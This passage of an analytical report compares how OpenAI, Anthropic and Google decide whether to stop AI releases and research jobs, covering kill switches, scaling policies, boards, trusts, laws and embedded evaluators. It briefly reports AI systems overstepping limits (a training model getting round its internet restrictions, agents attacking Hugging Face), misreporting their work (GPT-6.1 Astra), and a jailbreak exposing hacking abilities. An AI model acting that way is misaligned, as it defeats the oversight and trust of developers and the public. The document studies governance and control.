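1. A researcher starts a job, such as a training experiment, and the job receives an identification number. If a model will act as an agent, the job must also have an approved safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the work is safe enough.
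2. Each time the job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model asks Control Room whether that number is still authorised.
3. If a monitoring system or a researcher orders a stop, Control Room marks the job as terminated and refuses further requests. The model can produce no more output for that job after 35 seconds at most.

The delay arises because the software temporarily stores recent permissions to handle the number of requests. If Control Room fails, it refuses every request. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*, this protection already covered research on the most advanced models in November, and OpenAI planned to extend it to other research within days.

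The 35 seconds begin only after a person or monitoring program decides to stop the job. Under rules OpenAI described in August, the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a possible problem. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the work unless they establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The whole process could therefore take about an hour.

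This rule puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. In the earlier cases, safety staff usually had to persuade an executive that a model was dangerous. Here, the work stops unless a researcher can show in time that the alert is mistaken. At the moment of the alert, this is stronger authority than the SAG has over releases.

Letting a monitor stop jobs is also easier to accept in research than in a public product. Suppose 10 of a day's 10,000 jobs have a serious problem, and the monitor catches 9 of them but also flags 1% of the harmless jobs. It would stop about 109 jobs, about 100 of them harmless. A researcher may lose an afternoon to a false alarm, but shutting down ChatGPT by mistake would cut off hundreds of millions of people.

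Control Room does not cover the models that the public uses. OpenAI told reporters that it already has other systems for taking those down, but did not identify who can order it. The accounts of Control Room also don't explain who approves a safety case or who can restart a job after a stop. A stop would have little effect if the researcher whose job was stopped could restart it ten minutes later. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called safety cases an "aspirational north star", so the standard for approval is probably still changing. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* adds that OpenAI has not published how often it has used the system or how many stops were false alarms.

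OpenAI had already shown that it could stop work on a larger scale. On 20 September a model in training got round the restrictions on its internet access, and the company halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. A monitor had detected the problem. The leadership's willingness to lose 11 days of training reveals at least as much about its priorities as the speed of the switch does. However, the accounts of the halt do not name the person who ordered it.

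In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, a year after agreeing not to oppose its restructuring, and alleged that about 80 incidents showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has tested the claim yet.

### The five questions

1. Who could stop the release? The SSC has a veto on any safety ground, and the California agreement also promises it a right of approval. Kolter's testimony shows that releases have waited for it. The company's leadership could also hold back a model, and no public record shows whether the leadership, Jain's team or the SSC stopped GPT-6.1 Astra.

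2. What evidence counted? Tests of hacking ability led to the restrictions on GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.1 Astra, evidence that the model exceeded its permissions and reported its work poorly was enough to prevent a launch. The evidence behind the SSC's two formal requests for delay is unknown.

3. Who could override the objection, and did anyone record it? The leadership can reject the SAG's advice, and the SSC can reverse the leadership. Nobody has described an attempt to override the SSC. The nonprofit's board could try to change the committee's powers or membership, but it would have to notify California's attorney general before any material change to its authority.

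4. Who could act after release, and how fast? OpenAI promised the SSC regular reports on models already in use, and its power to require safeguards would probably extend to withdrawing one. No account describes it doing so. Control Room can stop a research job within 35 seconds of an order, but it doesn't control public products.

5. What did the public learn? The attorneys general published the SSC's main powers, but the contract that defines its approval right is still private. Its two requests for delay became public through Musk's lawsuit. OpenAI gave its reasons for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra on the day of the announcement, without the test results or the name of the person or body that decided. The PBC must publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission, and Not For Private Gain has asked it to include when and how the SSC has used its authority.

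## Anthropic's scaling policy, its responsible officer and its trust

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a board committee for safety and risk, as OpenAI does, but more is known about its other checks. A written policy ties a model's capabilities to the safeguards it needs, an officer oversees compliance with it, and an independent trust elects most of the directors. Anthropic went public in November 2026, and Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, asked who "actually gets to say no" when its commercial interests and safety aims conflict.

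### Who approves a release

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. The policy is voluntary and deals with catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, so it probably would not cover an update that only made a model flatter users. Version 3.0, a complete rewrite, took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by the end of May, according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026).

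Under the rewritten policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers every model in public use and some internal ones, estimates the risk, and gives the company's reasons for going ahead. Anthropic may argue either that the overall risk is low or that the marginal risk, meaning the risk its model adds to what rivals' models already create, is small.

Suppose rivals' chatbots already give a would-be poisoner a 2% chance of success, and a new Claude model would raise it to 2.1%. Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust would both have to approve the Risk Report if the company justified the release by arguing that the model adds only 0.1 percentage points, but not if it argued that a 2.1% chance was acceptable in itself. Anthropic writes the report, so it chooses which argument to make.

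Management seems to decide on other releases. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could require board approval for models above a certain capability level, so presumably it does not already do so. They describe the Responsible Scaling Officer as the person who oversees compliance with the RSP. If that is right, the officer's power is closer to sign-off than to a veto, because someone who checks compliance has no obvious grounds for stopping a model that satisfies the policy.

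| Person or body | Part in a release | Who appoints or removes them |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Scaling Officer | Oversees compliance with the RSP | Anthropic, which has promised to maintain the post |
| Chief executive | Leads the management that makes ordinary decisions | The board |
| Board | Must approve a Risk Report that relies on marginal risk | The Trust elects most directors, and other shareholders elect the rest |
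| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Must approve the same reports, can request an outside review of a Risk Report, and approves the choice of reviewers | The existing trustees, in consultation with Anthropic |

The Trust gained its powers over outside reviews and a right to regular briefings in April 2026. These will help keep it informed, but a review of a report doesn't delay a launch, and a model could be in use for months before the reviewers finish. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, by contrast, can halt a release.

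Staff who suspect a breach of the RSP can report it anonymously, and Anthropic has a policy on reporting breaches and preventing retaliation. An update to that policy, issued internally in February 2026 and published in March, added more reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something would count as a breach. Staff with ordinary clearance can read the unredacted Risk Reports, so an engineer could notice if the public version left out an unfavorable test result. An outside party checks once a year whether the company has followed its main procedures.

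In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed some breaches of its scaling policy. It had finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and some tests had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and doubled the interval to six months so that staff wouldn't rush. Longer intervals may well produce better tests, but Anthropic was able to relax a deadline it had missed without permission from anyone outside the company.

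### How the Trust chooses directors

Anthropic, like OpenAI's for-profit business, is a public benefit corporation. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says this legal form lets directors weigh the public interest against profit but doesn't make them accountable to the public. The Trust is meant to provide that accountability. It has five trustees, none with a financial stake in the company. They include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist who joined in October 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*.

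The Trust holds a special class of shares that lets it vote for directors but gives it no right to profits. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, the Trust "generally" elects and removes a majority of the directors. The seven founders jointly hold 50.1% of the votes on other matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

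Ordinary investors therefore can't vote out the leadership for delaying a profitable model. Anthropic has also warned them that its public purpose may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes. This protects a cautious chief executive but does much less to restrain a reckless one.

Anthropic's board has seven seats, and HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the Trust fills only three on its own. Other shareholders, among whom the founders have a majority, fill three more. The Trust nominates the seventh director, but appointing or removing that director requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the sister of its chief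 executive, Dario Amodei, is joining the committee.

Trustees who believed Dario Amodei was about to release a dangerous model could not dismiss him themselves. They would need four votes on the board, but they freely choose only three directors, who don't have to agree with them. The fourth vote would have to come from someone the founders had accepted or elected. Persuading a fourth director or replacing one takes time, and the launch might be a week away.

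A vacant board seat weakens the Trust further. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a forum post from before the listing, loops (2026) counted four seats for the Trust, one of them vacant. The Trust's directors therefore held three of the six occupied seats, and the chief executive could break a tie. Because loops expected the rules to change with the listing, the tie-break may no longer apply.

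If the directors did act, the law would probably support them. The forum post *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* argues that the board of a public benefit corporation could dismiss its chief executive and win in court even if it expected the share price to fall sharply, as long as it had used a reasonable process to consider shareholders' interests. The author still doubts that the Trust is a meaningful check in practice.

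Shareholders may also be able to change the Trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a "failsafe" under which a large enough majority of shareholders could amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent. The required majority was to grow over time. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the 2026 filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. The agreement that governs the Trust is private, so outsiders can't check exactly how many votes this would take.

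To thezvi, the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". That seems a fair description of its best-known members, who would be well placed to spot a misleading account from management but less able to question a test of biological knowledge. They depend largely on what Anthropic tells them about technical matters, which makes the new right to call in outside reviewers more useful.

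### The pause that Anthropic no longer promises

Under the first RSP, if a model passed a capability threshold, Anthropic had to apply a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-3, for example, guards mainly against people with modest resources who want to make chemical or biological weapons. According to the original policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work falls behind.

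Under these rules, Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards for some of its models in May 2025, including filters for dangerous questions and answers about weapons. Anthropic (2026) explains that in some cases it couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, so it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. The rule thus put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted weaker protection, whereas at OpenAI the burden was on the testers who had doubts about a GPT-4o update in April 2025.

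Anthropic describes the cost of ASL-3 as reasonable, though, so the episode doesn't show what the company would have done if the safeguards had meant a six-month delay. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force in May 2025 also didn't require an automatic halt. Under that policy, if Anthropic couldn't put ASL-3 in place at once, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels".

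The promise to pause also had an exception, which later versions of the policy broadened. Under the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor racing towards catastrophe. From the second version on, it could do so if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund, who found this in a footnote, had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever pause. They add that many people took the promise as binding and that the company failed to correct them.

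Anthropic removed the promise in version 3.0. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends to the whole industry. The first group includes the ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons. Protection against theft of a model by a hostile state has become a recommendation. Anthropic has also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they are clearly more effective and cost about the same.

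In place of the pause, the company publishes Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists goals it describes as public but not binding. One goal was to find ways round its own weapons filters at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to do so. Anthropic set a deadline of January 2027 and declared the goal complete in October 2026, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). A dated, specific goal is much easier to check than a general promise of safety, but Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result itself. Its *Risk Report* (2026) for August also has a section headed "Claude's review of this risk assessment", but Claude is Anthropic's own model, so its review is hardly independent.

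The timing of one change invites suspicion. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, the ability to do all the work of a junior researcher at the company. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgement than the company would like. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing aims of its own. Two weeks later, in version 3.0 of its scaling policy, Anthropic abolished both the threshold and the duty to make such a case. The new threshold is the ability to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

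Anthropic can fairly say that it didn't use its doubtful judgement to avoid scrutiny, since it published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway. It also says it wanted to change the policy before reaching the higher levels. Changing the policy in advance doesn't break it, but it does mean that Anthropic's compliance isn't evidence that the policy slowed it down.

### Would pausing alone make anyone safer?

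Anthropic's main reason for the change is that pausing alone could backfire. It argues in the policy that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member compared the old approach to "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

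Suppose five companies each run an independent 1% risk of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The total risk is 1 − 0.99^5, or about 4.9%. If one company pauses and the others' risks stay the same, the total falls to about 3.9%. For the pause to increase the total risk, each of the other four would have to go from a 1% risk to more than about 1.25%.

Now suppose the company that stops was much safer than the rest, with a risk of only 0.1%. The total risk before its pause was about 4.04%, and the benefit would be cancelled if the others' risk rose from 1% each to just over 1.025%. These figures are invented, but they show that the argument is strong only if Anthropic is far safer than its rivals or has a great deal of influence over them, and Anthropic is the main judge of whether either is true.

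The argument also applies better to training than to release. A company that stops training may fall behind. If it withholds a finished model, it loses revenue that would fund later models, but its researchers can still study the model. Anthropic could therefore have dropped its promise to pause training and kept a firm promise not to release a model without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund likewise think it could have made more unconditional commitments, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals.

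They accept the central argument, and came to view the rewrite more favourably. The old rules gave Anthropic a reason to deny that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it would trigger costly safeguards or a pause. They think a company that won't keep a promise should say so in advance. But they regret the loss of a signal, because a pause by Anthropic would have shown governments that it took the danger seriously. A Risk Report in which Anthropic found the risk too high but defended the release anyway would not cause the same alarm.

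thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also gives Anthropic credit for admitting the change, but argues that people had relied on the promises and that breaking them makes later agreements harder to reach, both between companies and with governments. This is the more serious objection, I think many readers will feel, because Anthropic's case against pausing alone is really a case for pausing together, and companies can pause together only if they believe each other.

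A company can rewrite its own responsible scaling policy (RSP). The policy can still slow a launch in ordinary circumstances, because staff plan around it and an executive who ignored it would have to explain why. It offers little protection once following it becomes burdensome, because that is when the company has most reason to change it. OpenAI must notify California's attorney general before it materially changes its safety committee's authority, whereas Anthropic announces changes to its RSP on its website. Anthropic also has a separate, legally required document for regulators. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company's proposals for AI laws, that this document is weaker than the RSP and has no binding provisions on models used inside the company.

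Version 3.1 made clear that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. In late 2026, Dario Amodei said the company had slowed its work on new models with a six-week delay, until January, and would extend it if it wasn't satisfied with its progress, according to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA*. He said no particular incident had prompted the delay.

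The delay counts against the argument that a company shouldn't act alone, since Anthropic evidently believed it could slow down a little without letting someone worse take the lead. But six weeks is short, and the people who chose the delay can also end it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says the risk from AI depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong. Anthropic's record so far is mostly evidence that it is willing to do this, rather than required to.

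### Mythos Preview and Fable 5

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, which it later extended to about 150 more. Amodei has since listed "delaying Mythos" among several decisions that lost the company money or goodwill. thezvi agrees that they did, but suspects that other legitimate considerations left Anthropic little choice in several cases.

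Anthropic's delay of Mythos Preview deserves about as much weight as OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. Both companies gave up sales of a model they had already built. It is not publicly known who made either decision, so the Mythos Preview delay doesn't show whether the Responsible Scaling Officer or the Trust could have insisted on a delay that Amodei opposed.

Two months later, the US government made the decision. Amazon had told officials about a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that could expose the hacking abilities of Claude Fable 5. The government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable and Mythos, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*. The government then imposed strict export controls, which limit the supply of a technology to foreigners, and Anthropic took both models offline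 entirely.

Anthropic's policy was poorly suited to this problem. The old RSP had listed hacking as a capability under assessment, but version 3.0 dropped the reference without explanation four months before the suspension. A Risk Report every few months would also be too slow to deal with a jailbreak found after release.

The government's procedure was also flawed. Amazon took its concern to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who already knew about Mythos because large banks planned to use it. Adam Gleave, who runs the safety research company FAR.AI, called the process "very ad hoc". Earlier that month, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block or reverse a release when independent assessments found unacceptable risks. In this case, the government had that power, but there was no independent assessment.

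Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, told Axios that any check required before a launch will face pressure to finish quickly. She would prefer regular assessments, perhaps quarterly, of the most capable models inside each company. Anthropic's Risk Reports come close to that timetable and can cover unreleased models. They would be a stronger check if someone outside the company wrote them and if a bad result required the company to act.

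### The five questions

1. Who could stop the release? Anthropic's management could, and it held back Mythos Preview. The board and the Trust can refuse to approve a Risk Report that relies on marginal risk, but no published decision shows them doing so. The US government forced Fable 5 offline.

2. What evidence counted? In 2025, tests that couldn't rule out a danger were enough for stricter safeguards. In the case of Fable 5, a warning from another company about a jailbreak led officials to act.

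3. Who could override the objection, and did anyone record it? Anthropic must explain in its Risk Reports why it went ahead, which is more than OpenAI's 2025 framework asks of its leadership. Williams and Freund's account of version 3.0 mentions no duty to record which staff objected.

4. Who could act after release, and how fast? Anthropic could take its models offline, and the government demanded that it do so within 90 minutes. Axios describes how the suspension of Fable 5 began, but not who ended it.

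5. What did the public learn? Anthropic publishes its policy, a log of changes to it, and redacted Risk Reports. Its yearly *Public Benefit Report* (2026) closes with comments from the Trust. The agreement that would show how far shareholders can overrule the Trust remains private.

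## A missing Gemini report and what outsiders can now require

Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports under a policy that it can rewrite. Google had promised several governments that it would publish safety reports on its models, which looks like a harder commitment to drop. It still released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then arguably the most capable AI model available, without a model card on 25 March 2025, and published the card three weeks later. Since then, California and the European Union (EU) have made parts of such promises law, and two companies have let outside evaluators work in their offices.

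### Three weeks without a model card

Google had promised at least three times to publish safety reports on its models, according to *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025). At the White House in July 2023, it agreed to publish a report on every major public release more powerful than the best existing models. Each report was to cover safety tests, the model's limitations, its effects on problems such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing. That October, Google accepted a similar duty in a code of conduct from the G7 group of large economies. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which also ask companies to explain how governments and other outsiders are involved in assessing their models.

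On 2 April 2025, a spokesperson for Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, said the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The next day, Gemini's head of product told TechCrunch that Google hadn't published a model card because it considered the release "experimental". PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt advanced AI development, records this explanation and what followed in its timeline, *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*.

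Whether the White House promise applied depended on how powerful a public model was, whatever its maker called it. Google had advertised that Gemini 2.5 Pro "leads common benchmarks by meaningful margins", so it is hard to argue that the promise didn't apply. Anyone could use the experimental version for free, and PauseAI describes the preview that Google released with a card on 16 April as essentially the same model. The "experimental" label still has some logic, since a company may not want to document a version it expects to replace within a month.

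For three weeks, outsiders had only Google's word that it had tested the model, though the card's lateness doesn't show that the model was unsafe or that Google had skipped its tests. The first card did not mention outside testers. On 28 April Google added a reference to "third party external testers" without naming them. It had given earlier Gemini models to Britain's AI Security Institute, but wouldn't tell Nolan and Kahn whether it had done so this time. PauseAI reasonably considers this the clearest breach, because the Seoul text asks companies to explain how outsiders are involved, "if at all", so Google could have complied by saying that no government had tested the model.

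Google did have bodies that reviewed releases. The February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* names three: Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Safety Compliance Council. If a model reaches one of the framework's danger thresholds, Google makes it generally available only after the appropriate council has judged the safety case adequate. The councils therefore have the power to sign off on releases, but only for a few severe dangers. Because the rule applies to general availability, it may not cover a release that Google calls experimental.

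The framework does not make a model card a condition of release. A council member who was satisfied with the tests would have had no reason to delay Gemini because its model card was unfinished. The employees writing the card had even less power, since the launch could go ahead without it. Google had promised governments a report, but apparently gave no employee the right to delay a model until the report was ready.

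OpenAI also published its system card for Deep Research, a tool that compiles reports from the web, weeks after releasing the tool, and critics complained that Meta's report on Llama 4 lacked detail. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Nolan and Kahn that if companies kept failing to meet these commitments, lawmakers would have to write binding transparency rules.

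### What California requires

The main duties in California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, apply to companies that have used more than 10^26 calculations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. According to the legal publication Lawfare, the revenue threshold is meant to spare smaller companies, although startups dispute that it does.

SB 53 requires each large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company assesses catastrophic risks, decides whether its safeguards are adequate, uses outside assessors, and makes sure its staff follow the framework. The company must review it every year and publish reasons for any material change within 30 days. SB 53 doesn't require the framework to give safety staff a veto, but a company that wrote one into its framework and then ignored it would break the law.

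The second duty would have applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro. By the time a large developer deploys a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a report summarising its assessment of catastrophic risks and the role of outside evaluators. The developer doesn't need to publish a report if it shares the model mainly to develop or evaluate it. Google might have argued that an experimental release fits this exception, but the argument would be weak for a product that anyone could use.

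Suppose a company plans to launch a model on Tuesday, but the report needs another eight days. In early 2025, the report's author could only complain. Under SB 53, the company's lawyers would have to tell the product lead that launching on Tuesday would be illegal. The author can now delay the launch, but only until the report is ready. If the report honestly states that the model did badly on a test, the company has met its duty to publish and can launch, unless its own framework forbids the release.

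SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the company has 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority. A loss of control over a model counts only if it kills or injures someone. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would probably have to qualify some other way, for example if a model had deceived its developer and so increased the risk of a catastrophe. Developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. These reports give officials information that safety staff may have struggled to get their managers to act on, but they give the staff no power over a launch.

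The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state attorney general can sue for it. A company with just $500 million in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 18 hours, so the fine alone is unlikely to deter a large developer from launching. The law probably works mainly by making companies' lawyers cautious and by exposing companies to the embarrassment of a public case.

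### What the EU code adds

The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as large-scale cyberattacks or help with biological weapons. One way to show compliance is to follow the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

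The code's eighth commitment covers the standing of safety staff. A company must define who is responsible for each risk, who monitors it, who checks that the process works, and who oversees this work at board level. It must give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. It must make risk assessors independent enough to judge without bias, and let employees challenge decisions without retaliation.

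The rule on resources could have helped Jan Leike's team at OpenAI, which he said was short of computing power. A regulator could now ask the company to justify what it gave such a team. But a head of risk may have a clear job description, a good budget and an independent reporting line, and still be unable to delay a launch. The code also requires companies to decide whether a model's risks are acceptable before going ahead, but each company sets the criteria and makes the decision, and the code doesn't give safety staff a veto.

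Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own tests on a model, and order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million. Models on the market before August 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, have until August 2027 to comply.

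New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will require large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's. The Decoder describes the act, California's SB 53 and Illinois' SB 315 as transparency bills. Anthropic supported all three, but Amodei now thinks transparency isn't enough and wants the government to be able to block releases.

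### A reason to promise less

SB 53 penalises a company for breaking its own framework, so the company's lawyers have a reason to keep the framework short. Suppose a framework contains ten promises and staff have an independent 5% chance of breaking each one in a given year. The chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. With four promises, it falls to about 19%, even if staff are no more careful.

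On 5 February 2026, about a month after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and treated it as having High capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards against misbehaviour by such a model, and that OpenAI had not applied them. OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work by itself for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. It explained this reading in the system card published with the model.

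OpenAI's reading may be what the drafters meant, but the company settled the ambiguity in its own favour when it launched the model. A law that enforces a company's own promises depends on what those promises mean, and the first to interpret them will usually be people who want to release the model. Not For Private Gain mentions only that some people have claimed a violation, and no court has ruled on it.

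In May 2026 OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote specifically to comply with SB 53 and the EU code. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI can be penalized under SB 53 for breaching this document. It calls the document a "watered-down version" of the voluntary *Preparedness Framework*, and its report identifies four differences between the two.

| Subject | *Preparedness Framework* (voluntary) | *Frontier Governance Framework* (binding under SB 53) |
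|---|---|---|
| A model with Critical capability | OpenAI stops further development | No such commitment |
| Outside testing | OpenAI works with third parties to test models and safeguards | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Safety Advisory Group | Determines how a model could cause harm, whether it has crossed a threshold, and whether safeguards are sufficient | Doesn't receive these responsibilities |
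| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Largely outside its scope |

The last difference matters a great deal, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were under test inside OpenAI.

Having two documents can reasonably be defended. The binding one can set a minimum while the voluntary one sets higher goals, and a company that could be fined for missing any of those goals would soon stop publishing them. OpenAI has kept the *Preparedness Framework* in force, as its pause in some of Astra's training and testing showed.

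The defence is less reassuring to an employee who discovers that OpenAI has skipped a step that only the *Preparedness Framework* requires. She can complain that the company broke its promise, but probably not that it broke SB 53, so the law's protection for staff who report violations may not cover her. Anthropic's document for regulators has drawn similar criticism, so the incentive in the law is a more likely cause than anything specific to OpenAI.

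California's suit against OpenAI could make voluntary promises riskier too. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he calls the company's safety and security promises deceptive, and wants a judge to order changes and make it give up any profits from the practices he objects to. The state also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Bonk (2026), in *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*. At that rate, 400 violations would add up to $1 million, the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53.

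OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified. If Bonta wins, a company might be liable for promises in its voluntary policies as well as in its legal framework, so it would no longer gain much by keeping ambitious promises out of the framework. It might instead make fewer promises in both. Lawmakers could limit this by setting minimum contents for a framework, such as by requiring each company to name the person who can stop a release and to record any decision to overrule that person.

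### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. They agreed to maintain internal controls, give a board committee responsibility for safety, and work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, so a court can't enforce it, and it doesn't let an auditor stop a release.

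Amodei and Sam Altman had gone further on 12 September. Amodei promised to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same and give them "employee-like access". This would be a large change from normal practice. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that June under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report before publication (METR, 2026).

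Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees received company computers, office space, and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that the company encourages staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval.

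Not all of Anthropic's evaluators have this freedom. The company has three levels of access, and only METR has the highest. At the lowest level, SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, needs permission to publish its findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the business they assess.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo Research is to test whether models secretly work against their developers. Transluce, another nonprofit, is to review OpenAI's own alignment tests. The fourth, Goodfire, studies the internal workings of models, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. thezvi thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, and relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying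 the company for more than $5 billion.

The terms of three of these arrangements show how much "independent" can vary.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Tools and systems broadly like those of Anthropic's risk assessors | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and safety cases |
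| Publication | No approval needed | Two reports, but claims from staff interviews need OpenAI's confirmation or separate proof | Controls its report, but can't publish results on models used only internally |
| What the company can redact | Narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model design | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
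| Explaining the limits | Can describe redactions and say whether it agrees with them | Can explain how redactions affect its conclusions | Can report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused |

The redaction terms are the most important difference. Nearly everything an evaluator learns inside a company is non-public, so the redaction right described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* could cover most of the evaluator's evidence. Anthropic's list of redactable categories leaves less room for dispute. The evaluators at OpenAI can partly remedy this by telling readers when a restriction has weakened their conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes this right as an essential part of Apollo's agreement. Redacting half a report may also make a company look worse than publishing an awkward result would.

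Transluce acknowledges that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, and decides whether to grant further access. It does not pay Transluce or its staff, though it covers computing costs. Mother Jones reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. The magazine argues that a truly independent investigation wouldn't give OpenAI the final say over so much of it. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the published terms largely support the magazine's description.

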